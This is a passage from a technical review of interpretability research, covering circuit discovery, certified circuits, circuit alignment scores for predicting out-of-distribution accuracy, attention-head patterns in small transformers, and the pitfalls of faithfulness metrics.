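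In the price-range task, for example, an early layer might store the item's price correctly on every prompt, and the mistakes might come later, when the model compares the price with the bounds. The stored price would be a causal variable, because changing it would reliably change the answer. But it would be correct whether the answer was right or wrong, so checking it against the prompt would never flag an error.

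## Comparing circuits when the data change

Unlike counterfactual simulation, which requires someone to propose the right algorithm before the search starts, circuit discovery requires only examples of a behaviour, such as 100 photographs that a network should label "crocodile". It returns the neurons, attention heads or connections that seem to produce the behaviour. A researcher can then repeat the search on drawings of crocodiles and compare the two circuits. If the network handles photographs and drawings in the same way, its accuracy on photographs might carry over.

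### Finding a circuit

Researchers begin the search by scoring each component on the examples. They can do this directly by ablating one component at a time and recording how far the right answer's score falls. A language model can have tens of thousands of connections, so they often estimate these effects from gradients instead. They then keep the highest-scoring components, ablate everything else and check whether the network still shows the behaviour. Critical decision paths are similar, but each describes a single image, whereas a circuit has to work for a whole set of examples.

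Suppose ablating components A, B, C, D and E one at a time lowers the right answer's score by 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.01, and a researcher keeps A, B and C as the circuit. If the network is 90% accurate when intact and 88% accurate with only these three, the circuit is nearly sufficient. If accuracy drops to 50%, D and E may do the same job, so that removing either one has little effect but removing both does serious damage.

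The result also depends on the kind of ablation. Setting activations to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and the damage may come from those inputs rather than from the missing component. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoids this with interchange ablation, in which a removed connection carries the activation from a matched prompt that has the same form but a different correct answer.

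### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which Xie and colleagues also used to compare paths. If the circuit for photographs contains A, B and C, and the circuit for drawings contains B, C, F and G, they share two of the five components found in either circuit, so the IoU is 0.4.

Large circuits overlap more by chance than small ones. Two random selections of 10% of a network's neurons have an IoU of about 0.05, compared with about 0.54 for selections of 70%. A difference in size also limits the IoU. If a circuit of 20 connections lies entirely inside one of 100, their IoU is only 0.2.

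A low IoU does not prove that the network changed its method. Senthil Kumar cites work by Chen and colleagues in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour equally well, so two searches may return different ones. The choice of examples can also change the result. Méloux and colleagues found that rewording the prompts for a single behaviour markedly changed the circuits that a popular gradient method returned.

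### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the components that depend on the choice of examples. In their main experiments on images, they draw 1,000 random subsamples of a class's images, deleting each image with a probability of 60%. They run an ordinary discovery method on every subsample and count how often it selects each neuron. A neuron enters the certified circuit if they can be confident that its selection rate is above 95%. If its exclusion rate is above 95%, they certify it as outside the circuit. Otherwise they abstain, which also leaves the neuron out.

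This procedure comes with a guarantee against a limited number of edits to the set of images, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one image. If $\tau$ is the threshold and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the chance of deleting an image, the number of edits is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Covering five edits at the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the images each time, which leaves the discovery method with few images unless the set is large.

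Adding one image shows why the guarantee holds. In 60% of the new subsamples, the procedure deletes the added image, so the votes are the same as before. Even if a certified neuron lost every vote in the other 40%, it would keep at least 0.6 × 95%, or 57%, of the total. It would still have a majority but would no longer pass the 95% threshold. A neuron that narrowly missed the threshold could also pass it after the edit. The argument therefore seems to show only that certified neurons keep their majority, although Anani and colleagues describe the whole circuit as provably unchanged.

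The guarantee does not cover a new source of data, since replacing every photograph with a drawing is far more than one edit. To see whether the circuits transfer anyway, the researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101 and tested them on other image sets, including OOD-CV, ImageNet-C (corrupted images) and ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to get wrong). The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes and the share of neurons in the circuit at that size.

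| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size of ordinary circuit | Size of certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The circuits' 94% accuracy is surprising because the whole network gets almost all of the same images wrong. The likely reason is that each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Removing the neurons that support other classes could push a circuit towards always giving the same answer. Counting how often the crocodile circuit also answers "crocodile" for birds and logs would show whether it recognises crocodiles. Someone with an unlabelled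 photograph also wouldn't know which circuit to use.

The neurons that certification leaves out offer some support for the method. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those that the ordinary method kept and certification dropped responded to hands and wrists. Dropping them made the circuit 34% smaller and raised its accuracy by 26%. A neuron that detects wrists would be selected less often in subsamples with few worn watches, so it makes sense that voting would filter it out.

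Anani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the shifted images and compared them with the ImageNet circuits. Certified circuits generally had a higher median IoU than ordinary ones, with the largest relative gains on OOD-CV (100%) and ImageNet-A (85%). The exception was ImageNet-O, where overlap varied widely between classes for both methods. The researchers attribute this to semantic anomalies, meaning that the images differ in content and not just in style. If an image does not show the concept, a different circuit may be the right result. Yet certified circuits had their highest accuracy on ImageNet-O, so a circuit can be accurate on new images even when a new search on those images would find different neurons.

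### A score for whole networks

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use changes in circuits to predict how networks rank by accuracy on new data sources. They find a circuit for each class in each training source, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, then compute a circuit alignment score (CAS) that measures how well the circuits match.

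They describe CAS as a prediction from weights alone, but finding the circuits takes more than that. They start with a pretrained network, freeze its weights and insert small trainable modules called adapters at several points. They then train the adapters and a new output layer on labelled images. To find the circuit for class $k$, they set each adapter neuron $u$ to zero in turn and measure the average effect on that class's score, $\hat{y}_k$:

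$$\Delta_u(k) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\big[\hat{y}_k(x) - \hat{y}_k(x \mid u = 0)\big]$$

They keep the neurons with the largest effects in each layer, 30 per layer on their smallest dataset. They connect two neurons in successive adapter layers if removing the earlier one changes the later one's activation by more than a small threshold. CAS therefore requires labelled images and activations from the training sources, but nothing from the new source.

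In image transformers, the circuits also include attention heads. Some heads appeared in the circuits of many classes, while adapter neurons were more specific to individual classes. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the shared heads move information between positions in the image and the neurons refine features. The ablations show that a shared head affects several classes, but they do not test what the head does.

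The researchers compare two circuits with a graph kernel, a function that measures how similar two graphs are. They prefer the treelet kernel, which counts small branching patterns that the graphs share. In a simplified version with two patterns, one circuit might contain the first pattern 3 times and the second once, while another contains each twice. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the products gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The same calculation gives 10 for the first circuit with itself and 8 for the second with itself, so the normalised similarity is $8/\sqrt{10 \times 8}$, or about 0.89, compared with 1 for identical circuits.

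A kernel can capture similarities that IoU misses, because IoU ignores how components are connected. The kernels take the neurons' importance scores and the strengths of the connections as input, but apparently not the neurons' identities, so two circuits made of different neurons could match if they had the same shape.

### Drift and entanglement

If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one source and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and there are $c$ classes, then

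$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. It can fall in two ways. In circuit drift, the circuit for dogs in photographs stops resembling the circuit for dogs in paintings. In circuit entanglement, the circuit for dogs starts to resemble the circuit for horses.

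| | Same-class similarity | Different-class similarity | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aligned network | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Drift | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entanglement | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Drift and entanglement give the same CAS in these invented examples, so a low score alone does not show which one occurred. The full table of similarities shows both which one occurred and which classes are involved. Banerjee and colleagues used the table to find a network whose circuits for dogs and horses were unusually alike.

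### What perfect accuracy would imply

Banerjee and colleagues argue that a network with perfect OOD accuracy must have well-aligned circuits. Their theorem assumes that the network classifies every image correctly in almost every source and that, for each class, any two sources could produce some of the same images. A network processes an image the same way wherever the image came from, so the circuits for both sources must include whatever the network uses on those shared images. In a companion theorem, they add that circuits for different classes must differ, because they produce different labels. They conclude from the two theorems that the similarity between circuits for the same class is always above some value $\alpha$, and the similarity between circuits for different classes is always below a smaller value $\beta$.

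The assumption about shared images is doubtful where it matters most. Few images could pass as both a photograph and a pencil sketch, and the researchers themselves measured almost no overlap between these two sources.

The proof also treats any remaining difference between two circuits for the same class as harmless rerouting, because both produce the right label. But a network could be perfectly accurate while recognising photographed dogs by their fur and sketched dogs by their outline. The two circuits could be quite different, and a kernel that counts patterns of connections could give them a low similarity. The theorems also don't establish that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. They show only that same-class similarity is above 0 and different-class similarity is below 1, so the first could be 0.2 and the second 0.9.

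Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to perfect networks. It would not show that, of two imperfect networks, the one with the higher CAS is more accurate. Banerjee and colleagues assume this and then test it. A separate result limits the error from measuring only a few sources. If two networks' true average scores differ by $m$, and this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between sources, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order with $M$ randomly chosen sources is at most

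$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}$$

If $m$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1, this chance is at most one in three with three sources. The bound applies to the ranking by CAS, and it extends to accuracy only with the extra assumption.

### How well the score ranks networks

The tests covered 48 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four training methods and three regularisation settings. The researchers trained the networks on all but one source in each dataset and compared CAS with accuracy on the source they left out. PACS has four sources and seven classes, Office-Home has four sources and 65 classes, and DomainNet has six sources and 345 classes.

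The table gives Spearman correlations with OOD accuracy. CKA is a common measure of similarity between activations. DDB and CSS are scores from *Inside-Out* (2026), in which Peng and colleagues studied how circuits of attention heads shift in image transformers. The DDB and CSS figures come from Banerjee and colleagues' comparison.

| Signal | Images needed from the new source | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
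|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, all designs | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from training sources | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA, all designs | None | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| CAS, transformers | None | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| DDB, transformers | Unlabelled | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| CSS, transformers | Unlabelled | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

CAS clearly beats ordinary validation accuracy, a baseline that many of the signals in earlier studies were not tested against. CSS does better on PACS, but it also relies on validation data that cover OOD conditions.

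Neither network design nor training method alone explains the correlation between CAS and OOD accuracy. Networks with ordinary training tended to have low values of both, while those trained with invariant risk minimisation, which encourages a network to use evidence that works in every source, had high values of both. But the correlation was still between 0.89 and 0.96 when the researchers compared designs trained by the same method, and between 0.91 and 0.95 when they compared training settings for the same design.

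The reported correlations are probably still too high. The researchers chose the number of neurons per layer that gave the highest correlation with OOD accuracy, a choice that requires data from the new source. On DomainNet, the correlation was 0.54 with five neurons per layer and 0.79 with 164. The choice mattered less on PACS, where every setting from 10 to 164 neurons gave at least 0.79. It is also not entirely clear where the accuracies came from. The main text describes testing each network on the source left out of training, but a footnote attributes the true accuracies to a public repository, DomainBed. If those figures came from other networks, the correlations would be much harder to interpret.

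CAS also needs several training sources. With only one, it has no circuits from another source to compare, and the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52.

The ablations show that the chosen neurons in each circuit affect the class scores. The evidence that aligned circuits improve OOD accuracy comes from comparing networks, and a training method that aligns circuits also changes much else, so these comparisons don't show that alignment causes the improvement. Researchers could test whether it does by penalising drift during training and checking whether OOD accuracy improves more than it does with a penalty that changes the weights as much without aligning the circuits.

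### Training a model to have a smaller circuit

Certified circuits for images still contained about a third of the neurons, too many to examine one by one. Senthil Kumar shrinks language-model circuits by changing the model. Each round cuts up to 30% of the remaining connections, starting with the least important. It then trains a small set of added weights so that the model's outputs match the original's using only the connections that are left. If task accuracy falls by more than five percentage points, or the model gets noticeably worse at predicting other text, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

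Senthil Kumar tested this on four simple behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those found in the unchanged model in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Some were small enough to test every subset of their connections (a circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets). Of the 19 small circuits tested this way, 11 contained no smaller circuit that still worked.

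The condensed circuits also predicted the original model's mistakes. Their median AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits with the same number of connections in the unchanged model. The comparison was possible in 11 combinations, all involving subject–verb agreement or the completion of a repeated pair of words, and the condensed circuits did better in 10 of them.

This comparison favours the condensed circuits because their added weights were trained to copy the original model's outputs, including its mistakes. The other circuits had no such training and were often cut well below the size they needed to work. Training alone does not explain the condensed circuits' performance, since the same kind of training on random sets of connections did not preserve accuracy in any of the 32 combinations. But their advantage in predicting errors may come as much from the training as from a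 better account of the original mechanism. The test prompts also came from the same templates as the training prompts, so the result does not show that condensed circuits predict errors on new kinds of data.

A better test of the mechanism uses indirect object identification in GPT-2, for which Wang and colleagues had already described a circuit of 26 attention heads. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of those 26, while the ordinary circuit had 61, including 25 of the 26. Condensation therefore left out more of the known heads but included far fewer others. When Senthil Kumar swapped the activations that should determine which name the model avoids, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit and 64.5% in the original model. Condensation seems to have made the model follow the published algorithm more closely, which makes the circuit easier to understand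 but a less faithful description of the original model.

### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, May 2026) studies two properties that affect any comparison between circuits. A circuit is consistent if repeated searches for the same behaviour find mostly the same components. It is specific if it supports that behaviour rather than the model's general functioning.

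Banerjee and colleagues checked consistency by finding circuits using separate subsets of images from the same source. On PACS, these circuits had an average dissimilarity of 0.096, compared with 0.501 for circuits from different sources. Random variation in the search therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between sources. However, if a network has several equally good circuits, the circuits found for different sources could still differ greatly without any loss of accuracy.

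Senthil Kumar repeated condensation with three random seeds. The median IoU between the resulting circuits ranged from 0.53 to 0.83 across the four behaviours, at least 45 times the IoU expected for random circuits of the same sizes. On average, about nine-tenths of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one, which suggests that much of the difference came from when the runs stopped cutting connections. But all three runs used the same model and data, so they do not show whether different examples would produce the same circuit.

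Removing a circuit can show that it is important for a behaviour without showing that it is specific to that behaviour. Removing the condensed circuit for completing repeated pairs lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%, while removing as many random connections lowered it only to 96%. A circuit that the model needed for every task would give the same result. Senthil Kumar also checked whether condensing one behaviour made the circuits for the others easier to find. The target's circuit became 2 to 16 times smaller, depending on the behaviour, while the typical change for the others was zero. The training was therefore specific to its target, but the circuit could still include connections that other behaviours use. To find out, a researcher could remove the circuit for one behaviour and measure accuracy on the other three.

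## Patterns that predict behaviour without causing it

Circuit discovery keeps the components whose removal damages a behaviour, so everything it finds has already passed a causal test. Li and colleagues instead looked first for patterns in small transformers that predicted how each model would treat unfamiliar data, then checked whether the models depended on them. Some patterns hindered the behaviour they predicted.

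### Two rules that agree in training

Each model reads a string of round brackets and answers "true" or "false". If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$, and the string has $n$ brackets, a model could learn either of two rules:

$$\text{counting: } o(n)=c(n) \qquad\quad \text{nesting: } o(n)=c(n)\ \text{ and }\ o(j)\ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j$$

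The counting rule checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to close one that is already open. The shortest string on which they disagree is ")(". It has one bracket of each kind, so the counting rule gives "true". But the closing bracket comes first, so the nesting rule gives "false".

Every training string satisfied both the nesting rule and the counting rule or neither, so a model could classify all of them correctly with either rule. The out-of-distribution (OOD) strings, such as ")(", all had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were improperly nested. Li and colleagues defined OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a model labels false. A model scores 100% if it follows the nesting rule and 0% if it follows the counting rule.

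The 270 models covered every combination of one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay, with 15 random starts for each. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the out-of-distribution strings, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time.

Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Eighteen of them, all trained without weight decay, followed a third rule on the new strings, answering "true" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. This rule gives the wrong answer for half of the training strings whose correct answer is "false", so these models must have relied on something else for familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to override it only on familiar strings. If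 so, a mechanism with no visible effect in ordinary tests can determine a model's answers on new data.

### Two types of attention head

An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight and passes on a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. These models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights each head assigned from that marker.

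A position counts as a violation if the string has more closing than opening brackets up to that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

There are two main types of head. A violation-detecting head always gives violations more weight. A sign-matching head does this only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions.

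| String | Opening minus closing brackets, after each position | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
|))  | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Positions 3 and 4 | Positions 3 and 4 |
| ))(((( | −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Positions 1 to 3 | Positions 4 to 6 |
| )( | −1, 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |

Of the three strings, only the first two could appear in training. Every OOD string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation. A head that keeps its sign-matching pattern will therefore favour the positions that are not violations.

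Among models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

### Predicting the rule

A model that only counts brackets doesn't need to track where violations occur, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model has learned about nesting. Li and colleagues tested this idea on the 180 models with two or three layers. Of those with a head that tracked violations on familiar strings, 96% followed the nesting rule on most out-of-distribution strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, since about a third of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule didn't have one.

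Across the full set of 270 models, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted a model's rule with an AUROC of 0.85. Depth, number of heads and weight decay gave a higher AUROC of 0.95. Someone who knows these settings can therefore usually guess a model's rule without examining its internals, partly because the one-layer models are easy to classify.

The heads are more useful for distinguishing models with the same training settings. Li and colleagues held out all 30 models that shared a depth and a level of weight decay, and repeated this for each combination that included models of both kinds. Predictions from the heads had an average AUROC of 0.73, moderately better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Predictions from the training settings averaged 0.54, which was bound to be close to guessing because the only setting that still varied was the number of heads per layer, which had no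 significant effect on the rule.

The prediction can also be made without the idea of nesting. The researchers trained a standard classifier on 15 numbers that describe a model's attention on familiar strings, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of these numbers measures violations, yet the classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 on the full set and 0.75 on held-out settings, slightly better than the hierarchical heads.

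### Removing the patterns

To test whether the models used these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions. Wen and colleagues had proved that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so this change removed the patterns without making the task impossible.

This ablation lowered OOD accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help the model apply the nesting rule, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads were about as strongly associated with the nesting rule as the violation-detecting heads, but they made the models worse at following it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result with smaller effects, and so did replacing each head's pattern with its average.

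However, the researchers classified heads for this comparison by their behaviour on the OOD strings, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. So the heads that predict a model's rule in advance are a mixed group, and many of them probably support the nesting rule. The heads that suppress the rule can be identified only by their behaviour on OOD strings.

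A head that works against the model's own rule is odd. Sign-matching heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, so Li and colleagues doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training. They suggest that the heads are either side effects of learning the nesting rule or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A malfunction seems plausible because, on ")(", a sign-matching head directs attention away from the one bracket that breaks the rule. Uniform attention gives that bracket an equal share, which may let more evidence of the violation through.

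The ablations reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed OOD accuracy substantially, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues think the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. The true correlation may be higher, because most models lost so little accuracy on familiar strings that chance differences in a test of 1,000 strings could hide part of any relationship.

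### Models that form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because these are the same word in every training sentence. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

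These models had six layers and about 19 million parameters. They differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so differences in training settings can't explain the results. The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had at least one such head.

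The reported precision and recall imply that about 45 of these 59 models (76%) mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head (40%). The AUROC was 0.76. This signal is useful but not decisive, since about two-thirds of all the models followed the rule.

The interpretation of these heads is also less certain than in the bracket models. Li and colleagues call them "main auxiliary-detecting" heads, but in familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The "doctor" or "male" neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation example was ambiguous in the same way. The heads predict the model's rule to some extent, but their behaviour on familiar data doesn't show what they detect.

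Ablating these heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and had no effect on familiar ones. The heads neither supported nor suppressed the main-clause rule. The 2026 revision of the paper therefore describes the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

### Changing attention in image models

People often treat attention maps as a sign of a model's quality, especially when the maps pick out the main object in a photograph. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested whether the structure of attention affects the robustness of image transformers. The study builds on work by Alexander Li and colleagues (2024), who trained new networks to copy the attention maps of a trained teacher network. These networks were nearly as accurate as networks that started from all of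 the teacher's weights, but less robust on images from new sources.

Ponnock trained nine small image transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Three learned from scratch, three were fine-tuned from a teacher network's weights, and three started from random weights but learned to match the teacher's attention maps while also learning to classify images. Ponnock defines effective robustness as accuracy on images from new sources divided by accuracy on ordinary test images. The new images were difficult photographs, artistic renditions, sketches and newly gathered ordinary photographs.

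Before training any of these networks, Ponnock recorded the conditions, the hypotheses and a threshold of 0.01 for a meaningful gap in effective robustness. This practice, called pre-registration, makes it harder to choose a threshold that suits the results.

The copying networks matched the teacher's attention very closely. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from it was 97 times smaller than that of the fine-tuned networks. The table also gives redundancy, which measures how much different positions in an image attend to the same places.

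| Training | Attention redundancy | Effective robustness of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.584 | 0.417–0.420 |
| Fine-tuned from the teacher | 0.513 | 0.491–0.496 |
| Copied attention, stopped early | 0.468 | 0.437–0.478 |
| Copied attention, full training | 0.467 | 0.485–0.490 |

"Stopped early" means that training ended once accuracy on ordinary images seemed to have levelled off. At that point, the copying networks trailed the fine-tuned ones by 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018, all above the threshold. Full training reduced the gaps to 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011, and only the last was still slightly above the threshold. The copying networks' attention structure hardly changed during this additional training, so something else must have made them more robust.

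To test the hypothesis that more varied attention would make the copying networks more robust, Ponnock changed their attention directly by adding a penalty on redundancy during training, at four strengths. The strongest penalty lowered redundancy by 0.025, just over half the difference between the copying and fine-tuned networks, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. Ponnock compared the effective robustness of versions with and without the penalty that were equally accurate on ordinary images. The average change was between −0.006 and +0.008 at every strength, and stronger penalties did not have consistently larger effects.

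The results behind these averages varied a lot. With only three networks at each strength, the 95% intervals extended between 0.026 and 0.077 on either side of the average, so the experiment could have missed an effect several times larger than the threshold. The penalty only lowered redundancy, while the fine-tuned networks were both more robust and more redundant than the copying networks. Full training had also closed most of the gap already, which left little for the penalty to repair.

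The better evidence is that robustness improved during training while attention stayed the same, though even this has exceptions. On images with artificial corruptions such as noise, the fully trained copying networks had an effective robustness of about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the one fine-tuned network tested. Ponnock concludes that the missing robustness probably lies in the features the networks learn, but the study did not measure them.

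In the bracket models, a sign-matching head predicts a model's rule even though the model doesn't need the head. Redundancy failed differently, because it did not even predict robustness across Ponnock's three training methods. The most robust networks had an intermediate level of redundancy.

### Prediction or mechanism

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability should specify the conditions in which a network may fail, as engineering tolerances do for an instrument. On this view, a pattern that reliably warns of failure is valuable even if the network does not use it. They distinguish the rule a model follows from how its components carry it out, and claim to identify only the rule. A hierarchical head is evidence that a bracket model follows the nesting rule, even if the head does not cause that behaviour.

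They also doubt that causal tests deserve their reputation as the highest standard. Their own ablations affected familiar and new strings differently, so a causal account based on familiar data might have been wrong about the cases that mattered.

These are good arguments for valuing prediction, but they don't make it a sufficient test of understanding. If predicting behaviour on unseen data were enough for an interpretation to succeed, the classifier with 15 attention statistics would succeed too, even though it contains no idea about brackets. The notion of nesting helped the researchers decide where to look and makes their prediction easier to understand, but it did not make the prediction more accurate.

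The bracket models also show why a feature that predicts behaviour is a poor guide to fixing it. Models with sign-matching heads tend to follow the nesting rule, but strengthening those heads would probably make a model follow the rule less often. A correlation can also fail when the conditions that produced it change, as it did for the invented fog neuron. To find their correlation, Li and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour on new data they could check. Someone deciding whether to deploy a single large model usually doesn't have that many to compare.

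Lee and colleagues want interpretations to meet both demands, and they propose three standards. A claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable by experiment. It should be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up in repeated tests and under small changes. It should also predict failures that nobody has yet observed. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three. In their assessment, sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and attention maps meet none of the standards.

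The verdict on attention seems too harsh now that Li and colleagues have used attention to predict new behaviour in two settings. Passing probes on reproducibility is generous given how badly many error probes did when Stacey and colleagues tested them on new datasets.

Lee and colleagues also criticise causal methods. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as changing a different feature. In one case they describe, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature that controlled whether a model refused a request, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. A causal claim can therefore be true of the data used to test it and still fail to predict the model's behaviour on other data.

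Meeting these standards may not add much to ordinary testing. In the translation example, anyone who has written the deciding sentence about a female doctor can see from the translation whether the model is biased, without looking at the neuron. Lee and colleagues' best answer is that looking inside the model could suggest which sentences to try. Their example is hypothetical, but Li and colleagues cite a real one, in which Gurnee and colleagues studied a language model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it could fail, and confirmed the idea by constructing a kind of visual illusion for it. Cases like this satisfy both sides, because the same account identifies a cause and predicts a new failure.

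Causal knowledge can also improve prediction, as Huang and colleagues found with causal variables in language models. In practice, the two standards conflict less than they could in principle, but the bracket models show that meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

### Scores that prefer the wrong circuit

Researchers usually test whether a circuit is the causal mechanism by measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely the model's outputs stay the same when the signals from everything outside the circuit are replaced. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can give a higher score to the worse of two circuits.

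They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. For each circuit they calculated its faithfulness, $F$, from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output probabilities and the intact model's. They also measured $Q$, the share of answers on unseen prompts that matched the intact model's, or in one task the share that were correct. If $B$ is the circuit with better answers and $W$ is the one with worse answers, faithfulness misranks the pair when

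$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The table shows how often this happened with circuits from four automatic search methods, on four tasks in small language models such as GPT-2. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, ACDC tests connections by removing them, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The researchers calculated faithfulness with replacement signals that were either taken from another prompt or set to zero. The loss is the average difference in $Q$ for the misranked pairs.

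| Search method | Misranked, signals from another prompt | Loss | Misranked, signals set to zero | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to context distortion, their term for the unfamiliar inputs that a circuit's components receive when signals from outside the circuit are replaced. Suppose circuit A contains the components that produce an answer, but one of them depends on a steady signal from outside the circuit. Replacing that signal could make A look worse than circuit B, which is less affected by the replacement but describes the intact model less accurately.

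To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 of these cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so it would be useful to know how often the same procedure could reverse a correct ranking. The researchers acknowledge that restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not compute itself.

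The result undermines faithfulness scores less than the percentages suggest. When the replacements came from another prompt, the average loss was at most two percentage points. With 100 test prompts for each task, that is a difference of one or two answers, so some misrankings are probably noise. $Q$ also depends on replacing signals from outside the circuit, so it too does not measure the circuit in its normal conditions.

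The case against setting signals to zero is much stronger. Part of it comes from InterpBench, a collection of small models that researchers built to contain known mechanisms. Geng and colleagues swapped some components of each known circuit for others and compared the altered circuits with the original. In one model, faithfulness measured with zeros misranked 72% of these comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. The known circuit reproduced 99.9% of the model's answers, so a loss that large means that the altered circuits that scored higher on faithfulness had lost much of the mechanism. When faithfulness was measured with signals from another prompt, it misranked only 1% of the comparisons for the same model. A search that uses the wrong kind of ablation could therefore reject the right mechanism after finding it.

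This problem is separate from circuit consistency, since a search could return the same circuit every time if its score consistently ranks the wrong one highest. Better scores would not fully solve it, because $Q$ measures answers and two different mechanisms can give the same answers. Researchers who want to recover a mechanism still judge it partly by what it predicts.

### A competition to predict failures

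A direct way to compare methods is to use them all to predict the same unknown results. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to do this, using problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad and similar contests. Each case consists of a problem, a language model that solves it, and a way of altering the problem. Entrants must predict whether the model will also solve most of the altered versions.

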